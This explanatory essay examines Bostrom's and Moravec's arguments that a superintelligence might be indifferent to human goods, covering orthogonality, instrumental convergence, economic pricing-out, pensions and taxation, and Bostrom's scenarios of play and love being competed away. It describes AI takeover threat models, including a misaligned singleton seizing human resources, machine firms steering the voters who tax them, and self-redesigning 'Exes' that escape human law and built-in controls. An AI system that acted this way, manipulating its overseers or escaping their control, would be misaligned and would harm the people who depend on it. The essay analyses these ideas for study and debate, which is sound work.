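# Would a superintelligence care about human goods? The arguments of Bostrom and Moravec for indifference and elimination

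## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Writers on artificial intelligence have long asked whether such a mind would care about the things people care about, or at least leave room for them. Two of them gave reasons for doubt that others still repeat. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to outcompete humans for the resources needed to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a mind can be highly intelligent without valuing anything that humans value. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) cautioned against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, among them scientific curiosity, concern for others and "a taste for refined culture or for the simple pleasures in life".

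Bostrom argued that intelligence alone does not guarantee that a superintelligence will value human goods. He allowed that designers might, with deliberate effort, build one that does, but he thought it just as possible, and probably easier, to build one that values nothing except calculating the digits of pi. A superintelligence could also understand human goods without valuing them. It would presumably know more about why people love music than any musicologist does, yet it might not mind if people stopped making it.

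### Superintelligence, human goods and goals

The definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such a mind must excel. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either. It achieves things no single scientist could, but it is too loosely joined to hold a conversation or count as one intellect.

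If the "wisdom" in that list includes caring about the right things, then a superintelligence cares about the right things by definition, and there is nothing left to argue about. Bostrom later avoided this problem by using "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. In that sense, a mind can be highly intelligent whether or not its goals are good.

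Human goods are the things people value for their own sake, such as pleasure, love, friendship, play, art and knowledge, together with the human lives that contain them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps with a final goal. For example, a commuter wants to catch the 7.40 train only to get to work. She works mostly for the money, and she spends some of it on evenings with friends, which she wants for their own sake.

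The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another, and the difference matters for human safety. A superintelligence might protect people only because it needs them to run its power stations. Keeping them alive would then be an instrumental goal, and the superintelligence would have no reason to continue once robots could run the stations.

### Care, slight concern, indifference and hostility

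Suppose a builder buys a plot of land where birds are nesting. If the builder cares about the birds, their welfare changes the plans. The builder waits until the young have flown, or puts the house at the other end of the plot, and pays the extra cost.

A builder who cares slightly about the birds gives them a small but nonzero weight. They will gladly start in a different corner if that adds an hour of work, but they won't redesign the house.

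An indifferent builder gives the nests no weight, for or against, and would have drawn the same plans for an empty plot. Whether the birds live depends on whether they nested out of the way, in the boundary hedge for example, or in a tree where the foundations will go.

Hostility means wanting the birds dead for its own sake. A hostile builder pays someone to clear the hedge as well.

Indifference and hostility have the same result for the birds in the tree and different results only for the birds in the hedge. Slight concern is hard to tell from indifference when sparing the nests means giving up a lot, but easy to tell from it when sparing them means giving up almost nothing. Much of the dispute about superintelligence depends on this last difference, because a very powerful agent might give up little by leaving humanity alone.

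These attitudes concern only final goals, so an indifferent builder may still leave every nest in place because an inspector is coming. The example is weak because builders are human, and most people feel some sympathy for a nest of chicks, so complete indifference seems pathological. Bostrom argued that this intuition does not carry over to machines. Even an alien would have evolved, and so would probably have motives to do with food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind, he wrote, need not care about any of these for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

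### Three ways for things to go badly

Humans might die out. In the best-known illustration, from Bostrom's earlier paper, a well-meaning team designs a superintelligence badly, so its top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Humans might instead survive without power. *Robots* (1999), a notice in The Futurist of Moravec's book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, reported his suggestion that superior machines may reduce people to the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. A pet can have a pleasant life, with play and affection, so many human goods could last in such a world, but people would no longer have any say in whether those goods lasted.

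Minds might also survive while human goods vanish. Bostrom warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. A civilisation of busy, capable successors who never play and love nobody would fit the description. It might have plenty of intelligence, and it might even have come about without any deaths if people had changed themselves into such beings step by step.

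An argument for one of these outcomes is rarely an argument for the others. Showing that machines would keep humans alive does not show that humans would govern themselves. Even if it were proven that biological humans will die out, their successors might still have friendships and make art.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. According to a biography from Elon University, he caused "a lot of consternation" with *Mind Children*, a book that predicted the rise of machines and the extinction of humans. But Moravec, as quoted in The Futurist, regarded it as natural for intelligent machines to surpass their human parents. He called them the "children of our minds" and said they would learn human skills and share human goals.

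Many readers met the argument through Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a magazine essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who quoted a long passage from *Robot* with alarm. In outline the reasoning runs:

1. Machines become better competitors than humans.
2. In a completely free market, machine industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and so push the price of what humans live on beyond what humans can pay.
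3. Therefore humans disappear, unless something intervenes.

Moravec's argument holds whatever the machines want. He wrote that robotic industries would drive prices up "incidentally", as a side effect of competing with each other. The argument requires only machines that are better than people at running businesses, not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The "unless" is important, and Joy's alarm makes it easy to miss. In the passage Joy quoted, Moravec noted that real markets are not completely free and that governments could tax robot industries to support people, "perhaps for a long while". Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, was even more optimistic. He expected voters to secure themselves a pension from the robot economy and to write protective laws into the machines' software, and he described the result as "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human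 race". So the argument is best read as an account of what competition does to people whom nobody protects. Moravec did not think the protection would last for ever.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom, who was born in Sweden, was a professor at Oxford. There he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to *Media resources and contact information*, a page on one of his websites. He now leads research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller. His argument has more steps than Moravec's:

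1. Intelligence does not fix final goals. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. The final goals that a superintelligence actually has may leave out human goods.
3. Almost any final goal makes resources useful (part of the instrumental convergence thesis, on which agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same instrumental ones).
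4. Humans occupy resources, and their bodies consist of them.
5. A superintelligence could take those resources.

A superintelligence might therefore destroy humanity, or what humanity needs to survive, without ill will. Bostrom observed in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

The orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not fix a system's goals, is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. The premise that a superintelligence's actual goals may omit human goods is about likelihood, and it depends on how people build these systems. Bostrom supported this premise only briefly in 2012, arguing that simple goals such as counting grains of sand would be easier to give a machine than humanlike values. One can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the argument, by holding that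 developers will produce machines with at least slight concern for people.

The final premise, about power, is easiest to grant for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. Moravec instead imagined many competing machine firms. This difference affects which remedies could work. Even if every machine in Moravec's market were mildly fond of people, firms that spent resources acting on that fondness might lose ground to firms that did not, and people could still be priced out. Giving machines good values would therefore answer Bostrom's argument directly but Moravec's only in part. A tax on robot industries, meanwhile, would do little to protect people from a singleton that had no reason to pay it.

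### The arguments in current debate

Both arguments are still made, sometimes in flawed form. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, predicted that a sufficiently superior AI would treat people much as people treat ants. They derived this indifference from the size of the intellectual gap, arguing that humans become "computationally irrelevant" when a machine has an IQ equivalent of 1,000 or more. On Bostrom's view this is a mistake, because if intelligence does not fix goals, even a vast lead in intelligence does not by itself produce indifference or kindness. People's small share of the world's problem-solving capacity affects how useful they are, which settles only whether a machine would have instrumental reasons to keep them.

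In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide better evidence of what people now argue. They collected what guests said about AI risk on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. A group of language models then broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

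The guests reached 209 conclusions about extinction and similar catastrophes: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists and looked for their root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the pair settled everything else. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of these disagreements, forecasts 26 per cent, and value judgements only 11 per cent, less than their share of the premises. The pair described in most detail is the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether its failures would be recoverable.

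The researchers also grouped the chains by the causal story each one tells. Several of the stories are close relatives of the ideas above.

| Causal story | Side | Chains | Speakers | Nearest idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 | Bostrom's argument |
| AI renders humans obsolete and becomes successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 | Moravec's argument |
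| Competitive selection drives AI dominance | Pessimistic | 2 | 1 | Moravec's argument |
| Hostile AI uprising destroys humanity | Pessimistic | 4 | 4 | Hostility |
| Genuine intelligence precludes single-minded catastrophic goals | Optimistic | 4 | 4 | Denial of the orthogonality thesis |
| AI indifference or curiosity protects humanity | Optimistic | 3 | 3 | Indifference, with the opposite conclusion |

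Koçak and colleagues catalogued 70 stories on this topic, both optimistic and pessimistic, and the one closest to Bostrom's was the most common. Its steps include the claim that most possible sets of goals have no place for humans. The robot uprising seen in films, which requires the machines to be hostile, was far less common. These counts measure how popular the stories were among guests whom one host chose for one podcast, and the researchers did not judge whether any of the reasoning is sound.

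A few guests did disagree about values. One considered extinction by AI less bad than extinction by a pathogen, because the AI would at least go on to do something interesting. This is close to Moravec's attitude towards the children of our minds. The last row of the table covers three speakers who held that advanced AIs may lose interest in humans and turn to one another, and that people might be safe for that reason. Like Bostrom, they think a superintelligence could be indifferent to humans, but they leave out his further claim that it would want the land people live on.

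## Moravec's argument that humans would be priced out by machines

Moravec's argument also centres on land and energy, but his machines buy them. People lose what they live on because the machines can outbid them. Moravec had been forecasting the end of the human era for years before he included rising prices in his argument, and his forecast changed less than his reasons for it.

### How the account changed

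In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued from evolution. Humans pass on both genes and culture. Much of that culture is now stored in libraries and computers, but it still depends on living people to maintain it. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture can continue without those people. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and wrote that human DNA would be "out of a job". This explains why culture might no longer depend on people, but not why people would die, since they could live for a long time without work if someone supported them.

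*The Age of Robots*, five years later, describes how people could become unable to pay for essentials even as prices fall. In its scenario, robots produce the food and manufactured goods, while most people make a living by amusing or serving one another. Today a barber can eat because farm and factory workers spend some of their wages on haircuts. Robots don't buy haircuts, so when they replace those workers, money flows into the primary industries and stays there. Prices of basic goods plummet, both because production is so cheap and because customers are so poor. At what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essentials that nobody can afford.

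In the passage from *Robot* (1999) that Joy quoted, prices rise instead. Moravec offered the fate of South America's marsupials as a precedent, but his economic argument does not depend on it.

The two accounts can be reconciled because the falling prices are for finished goods, while the rising prices are for raw inputs. The price of a loaf of bread covers the baker's wages, the oven, the energy to heat it and the rent on a wheat field. Robots can cut the wages to almost nothing, which may make bread cheaper for years. Most of the remaining price is then energy and rent, so if bids for energy and land keep climbing, the loaf eventually costs more than it did when humans baked it.

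Moravec also changed his predicted dates. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's October 1995 interview with him for Wired, he said that in the 1970s he had thought computers might match the human brain by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he decided that it would take another twenty years. After plotting a hundred data points on the progress of computers, he settled on about 2040 as the time when robots would do every job better than people, and he gave this projection at least even odds. According to *Progress in Robotics*, Case's (2000) review of *Robot*, his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose from ten trillion operations a second in 1993 to about 100 trillion in the book. The general-purpose robot that he expected around 2010, able to clean a bathroom or repair a car, did not arrive on time. His market argument, however, does not depend on when such machines arrive.

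### How prices could pass human incomes

A landlord could rent a field to a farmer for growing wheat or to a robot firm for solar panels to power its factory. As long as wheat is the most profitable use, the rent depends on what people will pay for bread. Once the panels would earn more, the firm outbids the farmer. It spends its extra profit on more robots, which need more power, so it bids for another field. Its rivals have to expand too, or lose their customers to a larger and cheaper competitor. Each round of bidding raises the rent on the remaining wheat fields, and therefore the price of bread.

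Wages cannot keep up with the cost of living, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a robot do the same work. Eventually staying alive costs more than many people earn, and later more than almost anyone earns. This can happen even if no firm intends it, because if one firm took pity on people and left a field alone, a rival would soon rent it.

For humans to be priced out, demand for land and energy must also grow faster than supply, a condition not stated in the passage in *Robot*. If robots brought solar power down from orbit faster than they used it, energy would get cheaper and people would benefit.

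The robots' products also need buyers, and in *The Age of Robots* companies earn most of their income from human customers. Such firms cannot keep outbidding humanity as a whole, because they would shrink if their customers starved. Prices could exceed every human budget only if machines became one another's customers, with mining firms selling to robot makers that sell to mining firms, and each spending its earnings on growth. This is economically possible. A less exotic possibility is that a few rich human owners pay for the expansion, in which case everyone else loses to other people as much as to machines.

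### A pension against a rising price

Suppose a retired woman has a pension of 100 a year, and the food, water, heat and shelter that keep her alive (her subsistence bundle) cost 20. She can afford the bundle five times over. Now let its price double every two years. It costs 40 after two years, 80 after four and 160 after six, and it overtakes her pension after about four years and eight months. In general, with an income I, a starting price p and a doubling time d, the money runs out after

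T = d × log₂(I ÷ p)

which here is 2 × log₂(5), or about 4.6 years.

A larger pension helps little, because the time it covers her needs grows only with the logarithm of its size. Doubling it to 200 gives her two more years. A pension of 1,000, fifty times what she needs at the start, lasts a little over eleven years.

She might instead have shares in robot firms rather than a pension. The shares pay her 100 in the first year, and the dividends grow as the firms grow. If the dividends also double every two years, she can always afford five bundles. If they double only every three years, she can afford less each year, and after about fourteen years she can no longer afford even one bundle.

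A tax can support her just as shares can. Suppose machine output starts at 1,000 per person, and the government collects 10 per cent and hands it out equally, so that she again receives 100. If output and the price of the bundle both double every two years, she can keep buying five bundles. The government could cut the rate to 2 per cent and she would still have just enough to live on. But if the government can tax only some of the machines, and their output doubles every three years, she will again be unable to afford a full bundle after fourteen years.

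| Year | Price of the bundle | Bundles bought by a fixed pension | Bundles bought by income doubling every two years | Bundles bought by income doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 160 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,280 | 0.08 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 10,240 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.6 |

These numbers are invented, and doubling every two years is very fast. Slower growth would only delay the outcome. If the price doubled every twenty years, the fixed pension would last about 46 years, which is still shorter than many lives.

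So people can survive without matching the machines at work, provided they keep a claim on machine output that grows about as fast as the price of what they need. The claim can be quite small.

### Votes, pensions and built-in laws

Moravec credited James Albus, a US government automation expert, with suggesting in the early 1980s that every citizen should receive stock in trusts that owned automated industries. People could sell their stock, however, and Moravec remarked that those who squandered it could work for others, but by then work might pay very little.

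Moravec put more weight on taxes. The US social security system already moves money from workers to the retired, and he expected general taxes to top it up as the population aged. Taxes on robot companies could then supply a growing share of the money while the government gradually lowered the retirement age towards birth. He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that despite his "free-market reflexes" he thought redistribution was the only answer. His models were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money pays foreign workers to do much of what robots would do, and where most citizens seemed to him content.

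The taxes depend on human votes. Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote and had few qualms about keeping them "in disenfranchised bondage", since a designer can build a robot to enjoy its role. The votes in turn depend on laws built into the machines. He pictured a corporate mind made of a very powerful planner and much simpler modules that score each possible outcome as good or bad. Legislators would write the rules into the scoring modules, perhaps including all of company law along with human rights and anti-trust provisions. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. If an accident or a malicious human produced a rogue company, "police" clauses would oblige the law-abiding companies to cut it off or suppress it by force.

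Moravec admitted several weaknesses in this scheme. Communities that tax too heavily drive companies away, so each has a reason to keep its rate low. A low rate may be enough, as the example shows, but only if the companies stay where people can tax them. He also expected companies to study human psychology closely and, "like adults redirecting toddlers", use subtle cues to steer their customers, who are also the voters who set the taxes.

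Platt pointed out that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair a breakdown in the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws that control them, and called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

The voters in this scheme have little force of their own, so they punish a company that misbehaves with what Moravec called "force purchased from other companies". The safety of their pensions therefore depends on the built-in laws, and so on the machines' goals. This makes Moravec's remedy weaker than his argument that people would lose the bidding, which holds whatever the machines want.

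### The Exes

The protections apply on Earth, but Moravec expected trouble to come from space, where what he called Exes (former humans and former companies) would live outside human law.

The human Exes leave Earth by choice. People on Earth may improve their health, strength and intelligence only within broad human limits, because an unlimited superhuman with no built-in laws might trample the planet. Anyone who wants more has to give up legal standing as a human, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they get a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

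The corporate Exes come about by accident. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities push companies to do their research off the planet, where they have plentiful sunlight and thousands of unremarkable asteroids to mine. A company then goes bankrupt on Earth and leaves its research division running. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

Each protection weakens in space. Exes pay no tax to people on Earth and need no human customers. An orphaned division still carries its built-in laws, but it rarely meets a human to whom they apply, and it keeps redesigning itself with no voters to object. The Exes also compete, and an entity that cannot keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", while others use its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who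 stayed too long on slow Earth before leaving.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec still hoped that the companies' police clauses might grow into a planetary defence. By the 1995 interview, he was gloomier about people who stay on Earth. He described a sphere of competing machine minds spreading towards Earth and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences protect and support people "for a while", but the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

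In this last stage, the Exes arrive and use the Earth without buying it from anyone. A pensioner with shares in every robot firm on the planet would be no safer, because shares help only against someone who respects ownership. Moravec did expect a reputation for decency to be useful among Exes. He described two dangers, that humans would be priced out and that the Exes would simply take what they need. The second is closer to the danger Bostrom describes, but with many competing agents instead of a singleton.

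The second danger also requires the wild machines to grow faster than the tame ones. That is plausible if taxes and safety rules slow growth at all, because small differences compound. If equal populations of machines grew by 35 per cent a year in space and 30 per cent on Earth, the space population would be more than six times as large after fifty years. But the Exes exist partly because of Moravec's own rules. A government could refuse to let people leave on those terms, although he feared that some would then transform themselves in secret. It could also require every division in space to shut down when its parent company fails, which would close the corporate route if the divisions obeyed.

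### Heirs or a dystopia

Moravec thought people should give their machine heirs every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He did not intend any of this as a warning. When Platt described the outcome as humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would continue humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

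He also expected the machines to remember humans and to be curious about them, for the same reason that humans are curious about the origins of life. Given enough computing power, they could easily reconstruct the whole of human civilisation, down to the atom. A draft chapter that Blair printed goes further and describes an expanding bubble of cyberspace that memorises everything it consumes, including entire living worlds, whose inhabitants carry on inside as simulations without noticing the change.

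The economic argument does not support this hope. Exes that waste resources lose out to their competitors, so the simulations survive only if they use almost no resources or benefit the machines that run them. Curiosity about the origins of life has not made biologists feel obliged to provide a habitat for early microbes. Even if the machines did run such simulations, it is far from clear that a copy of a dead person would count as that person's survival, or that the machines would give the copy a good life. Whether such successors would be worth having is a separate question.

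Critics found Moravec's cheerfulness hard to take. Platt reported that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay on Moravec's ideas.

Joy called the passage on prices in Moravec's *Robot* "a textbook dystopia". He did not dispute the technical forecast and thought computers powerful enough for it might exist by 2030. But he rejected the idea of kinship between people and robots, writing that if people moved their minds into machines, the robots "would in no sense be our children", and humanity might well be lost along the way. He gave little argument for this beyond guessing that a robot's existence would be unlike a human one. His doubts about engineering are a stronger objection. After a career spent trying to build reliable software, Joy believed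 that people overestimate their ability to design things, and Moravec's scheme depends on somebody writing the built-in laws correctly.

Moravec and Joy agreed about how the machines would arrive. Moravec told Platt that nobody would force robots on anyone. People would buy one to clean the house, then upgrade to one that learns, then to one that seems to understand them. Joy also saw a series of small, individually sensible steps, but he thought they added up to a danger that nobody had chosen. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, and he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He conceded that governments would find it harder to police technologies with so many commercial uses. Moravec compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a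 rolling boulder, and he thought that turning technology back would starve most of the population.

### Comparative advantage and the working horse

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that better machines would leave people with nothing to do. A machine may beat people at every job, but while it does one job it isn't doing another. Suppose a robot can make 100 meals or give 10 haircuts in an hour, while a person can make one meal or give one haircut. In the time each takes to give a haircut, the robot could make ten meals and the person only one. If the person gives the robot's owner a haircut in exchange for five meals, the person gets five meals for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gives up five meals for the haircut instead of ten. The person has a comparative advantage in haircuts, despite being far slower at them.

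Case came away from Moravec's book believing that most human labourers would soon be "unemployable at any wage", and that poor countries would lose the value of cheap labour, their only comparative advantage. Strictly speaking, though, people will still have a comparative advantage in something, so there should usually be some wage at which it pays to hire them.

The theory does not guarantee that anyone can live on that wage. In the earlier example, the bundle costs 20 a year. If a robot can do a worker's entire year of work for 10, no employer will pay the worker more than that. If the worker and employer agree on 9, both are better off than without the deal, as the theory predicts, but the worker still can't buy the bundle. The haircut example doesn't show this problem because the person in it can always go home and cook a meal an hour. Someone who owns no land can't do that when robot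 firms rent all the land on the market.

Something like this happened to working horses. After tractors and lorries arrived, horses could still do plenty of hauling. They still had a comparative advantage in something, and presumably a carter would have hired one at some price. But a horse needs hay, a stable and a farrier. When its work no longer covered those costs, owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter, and within a few decades most of the working horses were gone.

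Horses differ from people in ways that matter for Moravec's remedy, since they owned no pasture or shares in tractor companies and could not vote to tax tractors. Many horses alive today depend on owners who enjoy riding them. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to what happens to people who have only their labour to sell, but not to those with property or political power.

### Wages and ownership in recent economic models

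Recent economic work supports part of Moravec's picture. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) modelled a world where artificial general intelligence lets computing resources ("compute") do all economically valuable work. He divided that work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. As compute expands, the economy automates every bottleneck task but may leave some supplementary work to humans. Growth then comes from adding compute. Wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace the worker, just as the robot's price of 10 capped the wage in the example above. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

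Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. If workers earn 60 in an economy of 100, and later earn 90 in an economy of 10,000, their share drops from 60 per cent to under 1 per cent while their pay rises by half. Fortune (2026), reporting on Restrepo's paper, described the ceiling on wages as low in the long run, but wages that are low compared with the size of the economy may still be enough to live on.

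Whether people could live on their wages depends on the price of necessities, and Moravec and Restrepo make different assumptions about it. In Restrepo's long run, output rises in proportion to compute and labour, so a shortage of land never limits it. In Moravec's argument, a shortage of land is what prices humans out, so a wage that looks ample in Restrepo's economy might not cover the rent.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) called his predictions striking and praised him for defining artificial general intelligence in economic terms. They also highlighted his work on how wages adjust during automation. This adjustment matters a good deal to workers, who cannot wait for their pay to recover in the long run.

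Two papers from 2026 reach more hopeful conclusions about wages, at least while people still do much of the work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts from the fall in labour's share of US income, from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. It proves that in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the average wage. The paper estimates that further automation would have this effect, though wages might fall in some sectors and inequality might grow.

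In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms can swap AI for workers. When the elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers labour's share of income. With the model's baseline settings, more AI still raises wages as long as the elasticity is below about 3. The paper assumes a value of 2, so a 10 per cent increase in AI capital raises wages but cuts labour's share by about 1 per cent of its level. Moravec's robots can do anything a worker can do, which would put the elasticity far above 3. On this model, wages could rise through years of partial automation and start to fall as machines came close to replacing people completely.

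*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which wages rise at first, while machines make human workers more productive, and then stagnate or collapse as firms replace workers with machines. Unless governments redistribute wealth or more people own the machines, the paper predicts unemployment, unrest and the kind of collapse in demand that Moravec illustrated with a full warehouse.

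So ownership and taxation matter more as wages matter less, and both depend on politics. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that concentrated wealth could bring something like the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to suffer poor growth and bad government. This is a problem for Moravec, who chose oil states as his model for a retired human race. A government funded by oil can ignore its citizens in a way that one funded by taxes on their wages cannot, and robot revenue might have the same effect. People would be wise to secure their share of machine output while firms and governments still need their work and strikes still give them leverage.

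## Bostrom on whether play, art and love would survive competition

Play, art and love could vanish even if everyone secured a share of the machines' output and could pay for food and shelter. The owners of those shares, or their descendants, might gradually become beings with no use for play, art or love. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two ways this could happen without anyone being killed.

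Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that because evolution has produced minds, language and reason, it will go on producing things worth having. He replied that luck may explain much of this record. If life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets, anyone able to think about evolution's record would live on the remaining one and see the same unbroken progress. Even a reliable trend can reverse. Bostrom did not predict either of his two futures, and he saw no strong reason for or against treating them as the default.

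### Minds that outsource themselves

The first future starts with uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Uploads can copy themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to manage its life, and each rental pays for itself. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but the uploads that rent modules gradually outcompete them.

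In this scenario, consciousness disappears without anyone intending it, because each module does one job and perhaps none of them feels anything. Bostrom compared such systems to corporations, which can be very complex but which most people think have no feelings beyond those of their staff. If unfeeling modules replaced the staff one by one, a company might become more productive with nobody left to enjoy the profits. Bostrom called a civilisation of this kind an "uninhabited society".

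Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, described small present-day cases of people outsourcing to the AI model Claude. A speaker Zhou had wanted to hear showed slides full of words that Claude had obviously written. A friend who had never speedrun Pokémon Blue prompted Claude to optimise a run and had a world record a couple of days later. The friend had outsourced even playing a game, but was still there to enjoy the record.

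Outsourcing might stop well short of Bostrom's endpoint. He conceded that human-sized bundles of abilities could be the most efficient, since a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module. Similarly, firms keep some work in-house because dealing with outside suppliers takes time and money. He also gave no argument that the modules would lack experience, and it is hard to see how he could have without an agreed test for consciousness. The scenario is possible, but nobody can say with much confidence how likely it is.

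### Workers who never play

In the second future everyone stays conscious but does nothing except work. Bostrom listed activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning when people enjoy them for their own sake: games, humour, sport, dancing, love, sex, friendship, parenting, conversation, art, literature, philosophy, scientific discovery, and food and drink. He called beings that keep consciousness and interests of this kind "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals spend every hour improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

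People are inclined to play, make art and love because these inclinations helped their ancestors survive and have children. Conditions have since changed. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly any men do, because people want sex and like children but have little desire for reproductive success itself. Bostrom called this an evolutionary disequilibrium. Selection would normally take generations to correct it, though he noted that the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman.

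Uploads could correct it much faster, because they can copy themselves instantly and the copies need no childhood. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be about 8.6 billion after 33 weeks. No economy grows that fast, so income per head would fall until most uploads could barely afford to run. A pension scheme like the one Moravec wanted would not help for long if uploads could claim from it, because the number of claimants would soon outgrow any fund.

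At that level of income, an upload that spends time on music has less to spend on copies. Suppose the number of music lovers therefore falls by 5 per cent each week relative to the number of their hard-working rivals. If music lovers start as half the population, they make up about 6.5 per cent of it after a year and less than 0.5 per cent after two.

Some of the activities on Bostrom's list might help an agent compete. Scientific discovery is useful, and friendship may help agents who need to trust one another. But competition would preserve only the useful part of each activity, and an agent might make discoveries or keep its promises without enjoying either.

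### Play as a costly signal

Animals and people do many things that look useless. A peacock's tail is such a burden to grow and carry that only a fit bird can manage it, so peahens can treat it as evidence of fitness. Biologists call this a costly signal, which is reliable because it is hard to fake. Jokes, poetry and sport may work similarly, by showing off a quick mind or a strong body. One might therefore hope that play, or even consciousness, would survive because future minds will still need to prove their quality to one another.

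Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without mating. Second, advanced minds might have ways to prove themselves that take fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on the applicant's financial records than on an expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, a signal can use up resources without having any value in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, competing chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their wealth. Future minds might show off in ways more like this destruction than like music.

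The point about auditing is the strongest objection, because it applies to employers and allies as well as to mates. But an auditor can inspect only a mind that allows it, and rivals often have secrets to keep, so display might survive between agents who don't trust each other. Bostrom left this possibility open, arguing only that the hope is too weak to justify confidence.

### Losing everything or losing ground

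Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition by losing all their resources to more efficient rivals and dying out. They could also lose while keeping everything they own, if their rivals expand around them. Suppose they hold 100 of the world's 200 units of wealth, and the world's total then grows to a million while they still hold 100. They are no poorer, but their share has fallen from half to 0.01 per cent.

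Bostrom thought the second outcome would still be a disaster, because agents who enjoy nothing would use matter and energy that could have supported good lives. Whether he is right depends on how much weight we give to good lives that never begin. Someone who cares only about people who already exist might have little to regret if they all kept their homes, friends and music. But even that person has reason to worry, because it is doubtful that people who own 0.01 per cent could defend it for ever against the owners of the rest.

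### Taxing the competition

One response is to stop agents without eudaemonic interests from arising. Uploads could prevent random copying errors by checking each copy against the original. But minds also change as they learn and grow, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom thought that preventing all such changes might require a static society that allowed no experiments.

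Bostrom preferred to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their eudaemonic interests. It could leave harmless unconscious robots alone, since they might make everyone richer.

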